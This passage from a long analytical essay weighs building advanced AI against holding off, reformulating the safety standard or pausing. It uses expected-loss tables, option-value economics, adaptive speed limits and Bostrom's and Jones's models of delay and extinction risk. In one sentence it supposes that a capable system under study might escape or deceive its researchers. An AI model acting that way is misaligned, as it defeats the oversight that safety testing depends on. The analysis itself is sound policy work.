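The credence that no premise fails is the only term on the left, so the case for holding depends entirely on it. If that credence is n and the other three cases are equally likely, each of the three has a credence of (1 − n)/3, and the right-hand side is 20 × (1 − n)/3. Holding is then better if n is above 20/65, or about 31 percent.

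Holding off can therefore be the right choice even for someone who thinks the argument against building probably contains a false premise. If they are 40 percent confident that no premise fails, for instance, building loses 16.4 and holding off loses 14.4.

The threshold depends on the assumptions. If the rival would be no more dangerous than this builder, the threshold falls to 25 percent. If a rival's victory would be a loss of 20 even when its system is safe, holding loses 40 when restraint fails, and the threshold rises to 44 percent. Doubling the higher loss from delay from 30 to 60 raises it to 53 percent. People who accept Bostrom's view of delay may therefore need to be fairly confident that no premise fails before they hold, which includes being confident that his view is wrong.

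### Doubt about a single premise

The thresholds are simpler when only one premise is in doubt. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), which tests whether AI models act on their stated beliefs, uses a general method for choosing between acting and holding. Let p be the credence that acting is right. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of acting wrongly, and holding has an expected cost of p times the cost of holding wrongly. The two are equal when

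p = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of holding wrongly)

If only the risk estimate is in doubt, building loses 15 if it is the wrong choice, and holding off loses 3. Building is therefore the better choice only if the credence that the estimate is too high exceeds 15/18, or about 83 percent. Someone who is 75 percent confident that the estimate is too high should still hold off.

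The same method gives 56 percent for the bar and 75 percent for restraint. Doubt about the bar most easily supports building, because if the bar is wrong, holding off is a serious mistake. This may be why disputes about AI so often come back to how much good the technology would do.

A company and a government can reach different decisions using the same threshold for restraint. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the people who proposed Plan A give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening. If there were no other way to stop everyone from building, a company would have to put the chance that restraint fails at 80 percent or more. That is above the 75 percent threshold, so a company convinced of the other premises would lose less by building than by holding off.

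A government that can make such a deal doesn't have to take the low chance of a deal as given, but it needs to know whether the deal would last. In the discussion below *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a comment apparently from the Plan A team estimates a chance of about 50 percent that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens by 2040, and about 10 percent that a secret project reaches AI better than the top human experts by then without detection. Even added together, these come to about 60 percent, which is below 75 percent, so a government with the same beliefs about the risk and the bar should hold off. The comparison is rough, since a deal that breaks down after ten years would still have allowed ten years of safety research.

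### Comparing all three choices

Many people who doubt the argument against building will want more options than building or holding off. The next table gives the expected loss of each choice under two sets of credences.

| Credence that no premise fails | Each other case | Building | Holding | Reformulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 15.5 | 16.75 | 13.5 |
| 50% | 16.7% | 17.0 | 12.8 | 12.7 |

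At equal credences, reformulating is clearly best and holding is worst. The expected loss from holding, for example, is a quarter of 5 + 5 + 32 + 25, or 16.75. But equal credences imply odds of three to one that some premise fails, which is a strong claim about an argument whose premises each seem plausible.

With half the credence on the case in which no premise fails, building becomes the worst choice by more than 4. Holding and reformulating differ by only 0.1, which is far too small to base a choice on, given how rough the inputs are.

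Building is the best choice when the credence that no premise fails is below 4 percent, reformulating is best between 4 and 51 percent, and holding is best above 51 percent, assuming the remaining credence is always split evenly. Reformulating is best over such a wide range because it removes more than half of the risk that holding would remove, while causing a third of the loss from delay. Decision-makers who don't trust their credences can use rules that don't require them.

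The four cases leave out combinations in which two or three premises fail together. In the earlier example of three independent premises at 80 percent each, these combinations have a total credence of 10.4 percent. If they are included, and if each failure has the same effect as before and the rival's risk is always a quarter higher than this builder's, building loses 16.4, holding 12.4 and reformulating 12.2.

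If the combinations are left out and the other credences are scaled up to 100 percent, the expected losses are 17.4 for building, 11.7 for holding off and 12.4 for changing the standard. Including the combinations makes holding off worse than changing the standard, mainly because of the case in which the risk is low and delay is very harmful, where holding off loses 32 and building only 2. Building has by far the largest expected loss in both calculations.

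### Leaving out the case in which no premise fails

A committee that believes the argument against building is wrong somewhere may ask its members, "Which premise fails?" This leaves out the possibility that no premise fails, which is the top row of the loss table and the only case in which holding off clearly wins. The question still seems open-minded because it doesn't favour any of the three answers.

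Holding loses more than building in every remaining row (5 against 2, 32 against 20, and 25 against 20), and it also loses more than reformulating in each. No division of credence among these rows can therefore make holding the best choice. With a third of the credence on each row, building loses 14, reformulating 14.3 and holding 20.7. The wording of the question would rule out holding however carefully the members debated the three premises.

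A committee's members might put 50 percent on no premise failing and divide the rest equally among the three premises. If the chair asks only which premise fails, they will answer with a third for each. Their beliefs haven't changed, but the expected loss from holding off, calculated from their answers, rises from 12.8 to 20.7, and building goes from the worst choice to the best. A better question is "Does any premise fail, and if so, which?", because the members then also have to say how likely it is that the argument is sound.

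If the three panel members who each rejected a different premise are certain of their views, leaving out the top row represents them fairly. Averaging their views then gives each of the other rows a probability of one third, and building is the best choice by only 0.3. If each member thought there was even a 5 percent chance that no premise fails, reformulating would be best by about 0.1.

Reasoning backwards from complete confidence that "we should build" removes the same row, and holding then looks bad whichever premise is false.

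### A new standard that removes too little risk

Reformulating looks good in these comparisons because the new standard halves the risk. But developers may be able to meet a new standard only because it requires little. Such a standard might cut the risk only from 20 percent to 18 percent, with the same losses from delay as before.

Reformulating then loses 18 + 1, or 19, if no premise fails. It still loses 3 if the risk estimate is too high and 20 if restraint is infeasible. If the bar is too strict, it loses 18 + 10, or 28. With equal credence in all four cases, its expected loss is 17.5, compared with 15.5 for building and 16.75 for holding. The compromise is now the worst of the three choices because it delays the builder and adds almost no safety.

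At equal credences, a new standard has to bring the risk below 14 percent to do better than building at once. With half the credence on no premise failing, it has to bring the risk down to about 10 percent to compete with holding off as well. A developer who wants to replace a standard therefore has to estimate how much risk the new one would remove, and scrutinize that estimate as closely as the original 20 percent.

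## How much is it worth to wait and learn before an irreversible step?

The comparisons so far treat each choice as final. A builder can also pause, learn more and then decide, which may lose less than either building now or holding off for good. The gain from keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called option value. It is the best reason to give extra weight to irreversible mistakes.

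### Permanent harm and lost options

In the example, the loss of 100 stands for how bad a catastrophe that kills everyone would be, including its permanence. Raising the figure because the damage is irreversible would count the permanence twice.

Permanence alone also doesn't show which choice is cautious. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs only one way. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back, and a five-year delay to an oil project means five years without the oil. If people die waiting for a cure during a delay, their deaths are permanent too.

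According to Sunstein, people who call a harm irreversible may mean that it differs in kind from other harms, as the extinction of a species does. Anyone who thinks this of human extinction can enter a larger loss for it in the table. They may also mean that the harm removes choices people would want once they knew more. This loss of option value is a reason to wait only if people can learn something in time and act on it.

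### A pause that reveals the truth

Suppose only the risk estimate is in doubt, and a builder is 90 percent confident that it is too high. A pause has a loss of 1 and reveals whether the estimate is too high. The builder then builds if it is and holds off if it is not. The other losses come from the earlier loss table.

| | Estimate too high (90%) | No premise fails (10%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
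| Building now | 2 | 20 | 3.8 |
| Holding | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| Pausing, then choosing | 2 + 1 | 5 + 1 | 3.3 |

Building now is better than holding, and pausing is better than both if the pause itself adds less than 1.5 to the expected loss. Without that addition, pausing has an expected loss of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3, compared with 3.8 for building now. The gain comes entirely from the 10 percent case, in which the builder loses 5 instead of 20. Reformulating also has an expected loss of 3.8 at these credences, so it doesn't change the comparison.

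The gain from pausing disappears if the pause reveals nothing, because the builder would still think building was the better choice and would have lost 1 by waiting. It also disappears if building is reversible. If the builder could safely switch the system off as soon as the truth came out, and end up no worse off than if it had held off from the start, building now would lose 2.3 and there would be no reason to pause first.

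Economists measure this gain in two ways, and *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) shows how they are related. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the decision-maker has waited, and is 1.5 in the example. The option value used in investment theory is the net gain from waiting, which is 0.5 here because 1 is lost by pausing. A claim that waiting has "positive option value" may therefore refer to a gain that is smaller than the loss from waiting.

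The value of the information also depends on how unsure the builder is. If the builder is 99 percent confident that the estimate is too high, the pause is worth only 0.15. If building and holding are the only options, the pause is worth most at 83 percent confidence, where both options have the same expected loss and knowing the truth saves 2.5. Below 83 percent, the builder would otherwise hold, so the information is valuable because it might allow building to start sooner.

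Real tests are sometimes wrong. If a test is right 80 percent of the time, both when the system is dangerous and when it is safe, the largest loss from pausing that it can justify falls from 1.5 to 0.66. A pause that loses 1 is then no longer worthwhile. The test would have to be right at least 88 percent of the time to justify that loss. For a builder choosing only between building and holding, a test that is right less than 64 percent of the time has no value, because building would be the better choice even after a bad result.

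### The irreversibility effect

The classic results on this subject come from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) examines how uncertainty should affect a decision to develop a natural area. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) considers a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Both papers show that someone who replaces uncertain benefits with their averages, and ignores what they might learn later, will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

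The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the idea with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Preserving the forest for good is worth 320 if it turns out to be precious and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it for now and clearing it later is worth 140 in both cases. A government that waits to learn which case holds can therefore get 320 if the forest is precious and 140 if it isn't. At even odds, waiting is worth 230 on average, compared with 190 for a promise to preserve the forest forever. Clearing it at once makes sense only if the farmland is worth more than 230.

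Suppose the choice is all or nothing, with uncertain losses b from building and h from holding off. Someone who chooses before learning the truth has an expected loss of at least the smaller of E[b] and E[h], where E is the expected value. Someone who learns the truth first has an expected loss of E[min(b, h)], which is never larger. New information therefore makes waiting more attractive or leaves its appeal unchanged, but it doesn't help someone who has already taken the irreversible step.

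Waiting is not always right, because the losses from delay may exceed the value of the information. Later economists also found that the effect can fail when the choice is a matter of degree. *Option Value and Flexibility* (Salanié and Treich, 2009) shows that the classic result depends on two assumptions, that today's decision affects the future only by limiting later choices and that it cannot be reversed. If reversal is possible but expensive, and costs more the further it goes, better information can push today's decision in either direction. Much of AI development can be reversed only at a cost. For example, a company can withdraw a model from its own service, though it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

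*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studied harms that build up with use, such as the effects of carbon dioxide. The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on prevention. People can save effort by waiting until they know how much prevention they need, but waiting also leaves them facing a greater risk later, which is a reason to start now.

In Gollier and colleagues' model, expected learning justifies earlier prevention only if "prudence is larger than twice absolute risk aversion". Prudence is the tendency to save more when future income becomes riskier. For one standard family of preferences, the condition holds only if each doubling of consumption adds more to well-being than the last. Jones's limits on acceptable AI risk assumed that each doubling adds the same amount or less, so under those assumptions the result does not support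 extra caution. However, the model covers gradual damage, not a catastrophe that ends consumption altogether.

Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the effect is more robust than this literature suggests. They argue that the conditions other economists had proposed are sufficient but not necessary for the effect, and that the real exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds widely, but that it fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

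This dispute matters more for deciding how fast to develop AI in general than for deciding whether to build a particular system, which is close to an all-or-nothing choice. In both decisions, waiting may also do permanent damage. The OECD raises this problem for climate policy, where governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions or quickly reverse the warming. *Quasi-option value and climate policy choices* used a climate-economy model to compare these two kinds of irreversibility and found that the warming usually mattered more. The option value of a precautionary policy was about half of the policy's opportunity cost.

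Option value can also be small compared with ordinary disagreements about values. The OECD cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than the forests' value to the rest of the world. The same may be true of AI. In the running example, the pause is worth at most 1.5, while the two estimates of what holding loses through delay differ by 27.

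### What would a pause teach?

Safety research and tests are the obvious ways to check the risk estimate, and they can also make a system less dangerous. Reducing the danger is a separate benefit from option value, because it would make waiting worthwhile even for someone who already knew the risk exactly.

Nobody knows how quickly research would deliver this protection. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a company that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling too far behind schedule. In the main scenario, the most advanced system would carry about 57 times the permitted risk without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve the risk nearly six times. With all the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The schedule allows 30 months, which must also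 cover development. If safety research were only half as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the risk ceiling and the schedule.

Gan finds that research may be more productive later, when better AI systems can help with it, but a company that waits until then is unprotected in the meantime. An early pause may therefore yield less knowledge per month than a later one but still prevent more harm.

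Even a productive research programme may not settle the larger dispute about the risk, since most of the disagreement in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier project did not depend on anything the participants could check by 2030. People might learn during a short pause whether a particular safeguard works and still have very different estimates of the risk of catastrophe.

Doubt about the safety standard calls for deliberation about how much risk people should accept in return for the benefits of AI. A pause is a poor way to make time for this. In the example, a pause loses 1 if the standard is right but 10 if it is too strict. If the two cases are equally likely, pausing to find out which is true loses 18 on average, while changing the standard at once loses 15.5. It would be better to deliberate while the system is still a long way off, because deliberating then wouldn't delay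 anything.

Negotiation is the main way to learn whether restraint is feasible. If that is the only premise in doubt and it has an even chance of being false, the expected loss is 20 from building and 15 from holding. Knowing the truth first would reduce the expected loss to 12.5, so learning it is worth up to 2.5. But an agreement doesn't prove that restraint is feasible, because someone may break it later. A failed negotiation isn't conclusive either, since governments that refuse to sign this year may be willing after an accident.

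Rivals may also keep working during the talks. Gan cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading country stopped advancing. Under that estimate, a pause of a few months would shrink the lead, and a pause of more than a year would eliminate it.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by waiting, where information arrives as time passes, from learning by doing, where it arrives as people develop or use more of a technology. For AI, learning by doing means building it, which brings the benefits sooner but may commit society to something dangerous.

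In the model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. Its level, which could stand for how capable AI systems are or how widely people use them, can rise but never fall. A company chooses the level, and a regulator sets the rules. The company is more eager to go ahead than society would be, either because it takes a larger share of the gains or because it bears only part of the harm. It may also learn things the regulator doesn't know.

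Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets a cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows now and might learn later. The company may stay below the cap without penalty but may not exceed it. As information arrives, the regulator decides how much to raise the cap.

Theorem 1 shows that no rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee than the speed limit, whatever the company learns and however keen it is to go ahead. If the company knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than letting the regulator control the technology directly, so no rule can guarantee more than that. The speed limit always does at least this well. When the company stays below the cap, it has usually learned something worrying or wants to see what happens next. Because the company is keener than society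 to expand, any reason strong enough to hold it back is also strong enough for society to hold back.

Some other rules, such as certain taxes, can give the same guarantee, but the regulator might later have reason to replace them. Theorem 2 shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives this guarantee and that the regulator never has reason to abandon. A government could therefore use it without having to bind its successors.

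The theorems support a type of rule but don't determine how strict it should be. An optimistic regulator would set a high cap and a worried one a low cap, both consistent with the theorems. Amodei and Lifland could both accept the theorems and still disagree about how fast to develop AI.

The results also depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. The model has only one company, so no rival can overtake it, and the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. The company suffers whenever society does, so the model excludes a company that profits from a technology that harms everyone else. Harm accumulates from one period to the next while the regulator can keep learning and adjusting, and the model leaves out the possibility of a single disaster after which nobody is left to learn.

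### When quiet progress is misleading

Someone who learns only by building may be reassured too easily. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) studied this problem in *Robust Technology Regulation*, using an earlier model in which waiting teaches nothing. They recommend letting a company experiment freely up to a hard limit, which the regulator moves only when its own beliefs change. Without that limit, the company may continue because nothing has gone wrong so far, even though society would want to stop given the same evidence.

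For example, suppose a technology has an even chance of being dangerous. A dangerous one has a 10 percent chance of causing a visible accident at each stage of development, and a safe one never causes any. After ten stages without an accident, the probability that it is safe rises from 50 to 74 percent, which is still below the 83 percent threshold for building in the running example. A company that counted only half of the loss from building wrongly would have a threshold of 71 percent, so it would build at this point even though the evidence is not yet strong enough for society.

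### Facts that appear only in stronger systems

Learning by building is also an argument against pausing. Some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than any that exist, in which case studying weaker systems for longer would teach little about those dangers. Koh and Sanguanmoo themselves think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and continued scaling has taught people a great deal.

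That judgment relies partly on hindsight. A gamble can pay off and still have been unwise, and their own earlier model shows why an absence of disasters should give people only limited reassurance. But the general point about learning is sound. In the running example, a pause in which people learn nothing loses 4.8, which is 1 more than building at once.

A builder can also take a small step, such as training a slightly stronger system and studying it before deciding whether to continue. Suppose the step involves a fraction f of the total risk of building, reveals whether the risk estimate is right and causes no delay. If the estimate was too high, the builder finishes the system and loses 2 in all. If the estimate was right, the builder loses 20f on the step and 5 by holding afterwards. The expected loss is

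0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (20f + 5) = 2.3 + 2f

A small step that carries a tenth of the total risk loses 2.5, compared with 3.3 for a fully informative pause. The small step is better than the pause if it carries less than half of the total risk, and better than building at once if it carries less than three quarters.

The calculation assumes that the risk is spread fairly evenly over the steps and that a small step shows how dangerous a large one would be. Yudkowsky rejects both assumptions in his argument about first attempts. If a system becomes capable of killing everyone at a particular step, most of the risk may lie in that step, and the earlier steps may have given no warning of it. In that case, information from weaker systems is worth having only if researchers understand why those systems behave well.

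Going slowly doesn't make the steps themselves safer either. Gan separates the danger of having a system in the world, which grows with every month it exists, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. Taking the same steps over a longer period adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. Smaller steps therefore help only if people learn something or improve their safeguards between steps, and can still decide to stop.

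### Will later decision-makers use what they learn?

Waiting is pointless if the people who receive the information cannot or will not act on it. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, a forum post about human extinction, raises this objection to the claim that humanity should survive even if its future might be bad, because later generations could always choose extinction. According to the post, people living in a terrible future would probably lack the power or the motivation to make that choice. If they had both, their future would be unlikely to be so terrible.

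The objection to pausing AI development has the same structure. A pause is valuable because developers can change course if they get bad news, but that is when the pressure to continue may be greatest. A company may have spent billions on the system by then, or a rival may be close behind. Managers who would stop in most circumstances might find reasons to doubt a test result that threatened the company's survival.

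Let u be the probability that later decision-makers hold after learning that the risk estimate was right. If they build anyway, the loss in that case is 20 instead of 5. A pause costing 1 then has an expected loss of

1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (5u + 20 × (1 − u)) = 4.8 − 1.5u

This is less than the 3.8 from building now only if u, the chance that bad news would stop the project, is above two thirds. Someone who puts that chance at one half should not give up 1 for a pause, even if the pause is certain to reveal the truth.

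Later decision-makers could also fail to resume after good news, as wolajacy fears in predicting that a pause would lead to an "AI winter". If they were certain to stop after bad news, the same pause would be worthwhile only if they were at least 81 percent likely to build after good news. This condition is stricter than the first because the builder expects good news nine times out of ten.

Theorem 2 partly answers the objection, since a regulator with an adaptive speed limit never has reason to abandon it. But the theorem assumes that the regulator keeps the same aims and the power to enforce the cap. A later government might care less about the risk, or might be too dependent on AI to stop. One commenter on the forum post trusts option value most when "I specifically am the one whose options are being kept open", and much less when the choice passes to humanity as a whole.

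## Do the losses from delay cancel the case for caution?

The case for caution so far depends on the idea that we can still build later if we wrongly hold off, but can't undo a catastrophe. But the deaths of people waiting for a cure can't be undone either, and about 170,000 people die every day. A pause could also become a permanent ban, and then nobody would get the cure.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out these losses in detail. He asks how launching superintelligence would change the life expectancy of people alive today.

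### Where the 97 percent comes from

Bostrom first compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With superintelligence, he assumes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year, so people live another 1,400 years on average.

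If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years and never launching gives 40. Launching is better if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true when x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

For the general formula, let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life before and after. Launching is better if

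x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

The threshold depends mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

The 97 percent also applies only to a choice between building advanced AI now and never building it. People give up much less by waiting ten years, because everyone who survives those years can still have the long life.

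### How long a wait is worthwhile

In Bostrom's second model, the decision-maker chooses the launch date. Until the launch, people die at a constant rate of 2.5 percent a year. The risk of catastrophe starts at p0, and safety research removes a fixed proportion of it each year, which the formulas express as a continuous rate r.

Suppose the risk has fallen to p. Another year of waiting lowers it by about r × p. But a fraction m0 of people die in that year, and they lose the long life that a successful launch, with probability 1 − p, would have given them. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when the risk reaches

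(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

Starting from p0, the best wait in years is therefore

(1/r) × ln[p0 × (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)]

or zero if the risk is already low enough. These are some of the waits listed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
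| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 6 months | 10 months | 12 months | 1.1 years |

Both very slow and very fast research favour an early launch. If research removes 1 percent of a 20 percent risk each year, the risk falls by only 0.2 percentage points in the first year, while about 2 percent of people die before they can benefit from a successful launch. If research removes 99 percent of the risk each year, it falls from 20 percent to 0.2 percent in the first year, so most of the benefit of waiting comes within months. Long waits are best when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

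The formula also gives a bar, the risk at which people should stop waiting. The bar is 69 percent if research removes 1 percent of the risk each year, 19 percent if it removes 10 percent, and 3.4 percent if it removes half. The 2 percent bar in the running example would be right only if research removed about 70 percent of the risk each year.

In the example, holding lowers the risk from 20 percent to 2, a benefit of 18 percentage points. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, this takes just over three years, and about 8 percent of people die in the meantime. If it removes 10 percent a year, it takes 22 years, and 42 percent die. On these assumptions, holding is clearly right at the faster rate of research and clearly wrong at the slower one.

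### The model exaggerates deaths during a short delay

A constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year would mean about 200 million deaths a year. The actual figure is 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The average of 40 remaining years is reasonable, but most people alive today will die decades from now, because most are young.

The case for waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. With a death rate of 0.75 percent and research that removes 10 percent of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent, instead of launching at 19 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the best wait is roughly a decade instead of eight months, even allowing for the rise in the death rate as today's population ages.

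The correction also helps interpret the running example's two figures for the loss from delay, 3 and 30. At Bostrom's death rate, a loss of 3 corresponds to about 15 months of waiting and a loss of 30 to 14 years. At actual death rates, the waits are about four years and more than twenty years. A person who expects a pause of a few years should therefore use a figure much nearer to 3 than to 30, at least if deaths are the main loss.

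### Discounting, better lives and better medicine

People who care less about a year of life the further away it is should wait longer to launch if life afterward would be longer but no better. Discounting at 3 percent a year greatly reduces the value of extra centuries, but has much less effect on the value of the next few decades, which a failed launch would destroy. With an initial risk of 20 percent and research that removes 10 percent a year, this discounting raises the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years. With an initial risk of 50 percent and no progress in safety, it changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

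The effect can reverse if life would also be better, because an impatient person wants the improvement to start soon. Suppose life becomes twice as good, the initial risk is 50 percent, and research cuts that risk by 10 percent a year. Raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent then shortens the best wait from 7.7 years to 5.7.

Even an unlimited improvement would not justify launching however high the risk. At a 3 percent discount rate and the same speed of research, launching immediately is never best when the risk is above 34 percent, because waiting makes people more likely to get the improvement at all.

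Medical progress without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90 percent within five years. Waiting 50 years would then carry a lower risk of death than waiting ten years does today. But weaker AI systems could make waiting more dangerous, for instance by helping people make biological weapons. In Gan's model, safety research gradually reduces this danger during a pause.

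### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a system capable enough to be dangerous exists, because researchers can then study the system and use it to help them. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that capability and pausing before full deployment, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

In one of his scenarios, the capable system is five years away, and research removes 5 percent of the risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months and 25 percent for the following year, then slows further. The risk falls by nearly half in those first 16 months. If the initial risk is 20 percent and nobody can change when the system arrives, the best pause is about nine months. If developers can also speed up its arrival, the best plan is to build it as soon as possible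 and then pause for 16 months, launching 3.7 years earlier than if they had neither sped up nor paused.

The advice depends on the burst of progress, which Bostrom assumes on plausible grounds but doesn't estimate from data. It also requires that a capable system be safe to study before deployment. If such a system could escape or deceive the researchers, much of the danger would come before the pause. Bostrom also notes that testing helps only if decision-makers let the results change their plans, a condition that option value also depends on.

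### How much risk is faster growth worth?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, starts with consumption instead of length of life. In his first model, AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, and each year of using it carries a 1 percent risk of extinction. Jones made up these figures for illustration. He asks how many years of this growth to accept, given the risk.

People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times their yearly consumption. As they get richer, this multiple rises, because they have more to lose and extra consumption adds less to their well-being. They should keep using the AI until the multiple reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk (10 / 1).

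If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the multiple reaches 10. This takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of 33 percent. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, the multiple reaches 10 after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, the limit is 5, and because the multiple is already 6, people should stop using the AI at once.

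In Jones's second model, adopting AI carries a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting for various benefits. Halving the death rate doubles the average lifespan to 200 years.

| What each doubling of consumption adds | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
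|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, well-being has a ceiling, so even infinite consumption is worth only a small risk. As in Jones's later slides, longer life raises the acceptable risk much more. Both Jones and Bostrom therefore find that high risks are easiest to justify if AI greatly extends life. Someone who expects AI to bring wealth but little extra life has much less reason to accept high risks.

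Jones finds that giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the highest acceptable risk of extinction, depending on whether AI extends life. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption, and each doubling of consumption adds half as much well-being as the last. If AI doesn't extend life, giving the future more weight lowers the limit from 7.1 percent to 3.1 percent, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation lives longer too.

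Jones's 91 percent limit, like his others, applies to a choice between building now and never building. He notes that it may be best to wait until research has lowered the risk, and that his calculations apply once the risk can't go any lower.

### Paying for safety

Holding off is one way to reduce the risk, and spending on safety is another. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that people will build AI and asks what share of national income they should spend on making it safer. In his main case, the risk of extinction is 1 percent over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of the risk.

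If only the interests of people alive today count, the best level of spending is 15.8 percent of national income each year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Including one future generation as large as the present population raises the best level of spending to 29.5 percent.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of national income, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. The result therefore depends on money being able to speed up safety research.

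If spending can speed up safety research, it also strengthens the case for a pause. In Bostrom's basic model with an initial risk of 20 percent, if research removes 50 percent of the remaining risk each year instead of 10 percent, the best wait lengthens from eight months to 2.6 years because each year of waiting removes much more risk. The risk at launch falls from 19 percent to 3.4 percent.

### A pause that never ends

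Bostrom warns that a brief moratorium could become permanent, or that governments could keep extending it without ever deciding that it should be. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. When the launch date arrives, the immediate danger seems larger than it did from a distance, and people postpone again. Repeated delays could also happen without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group may prefer to wait a few decades and leave the decision to successors who feel the same.

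The danger that a pause becomes permanent depends on who pauses. A leading company that pauses alone will probably resume when a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a political movement against AI. Bostrom thinks a strictly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no one could continue the work.

In these models, a threshold of 97 percent means that never building is as bad as a 97 percent chance of catastrophe, so a permanent ban loses 97 on the scale of the running example. If no premise fails, building loses 20 and holding loses 5. The next table shows how likely a permanent ban would have to be for holding to lose as much as building.

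| Assumption about the benefits | Loss from a permanent ban | Chance of a ban at which holding loses 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1,400 years of life | 97 | 16% |
| Bostrom, 60 years of life | 33 | 53% |
| Jones, faster growth, each doubling adds about the same | 35 | 50% |
| Jones, faster growth, each doubling adds half as much | 4.9 | No chance is high enough |
| The same, with half the death rate | 29 | 63% |

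A 16 percent chance of a permanent ban is low enough to worry about. Bostrom doesn't estimate the probability, and Grace considers a lasting stop much less likely than wolajacy does. For someone who expects 1,400-year lives, a pause with a fixed end date and a rule for resuming is much safer than an open-ended one. In most of the other rows, building would be the better choice only if a permanent ban were more likely than not.

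A pause could also backfire without becoming permanent. Bostrom mentions that pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it would do more good, and that an exemption for national security could move the work into the military. The control needed to enforce a pause might also make governments more totalitarian, which could be as hard to reverse as a ban. These risks are reasons to design a pause carefully, and they add to the loss from a badly designed one.

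### Who takes the risk, and who agreed to it?

An average over everyone alive hides large differences between people. If research removes 10 percent of the risk a year, Bostrom's formula, applied to individuals, implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch at a risk of 48 percent, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk falls to 13 percent. Bostrom recognises this conflict and argues that giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and more to gain.

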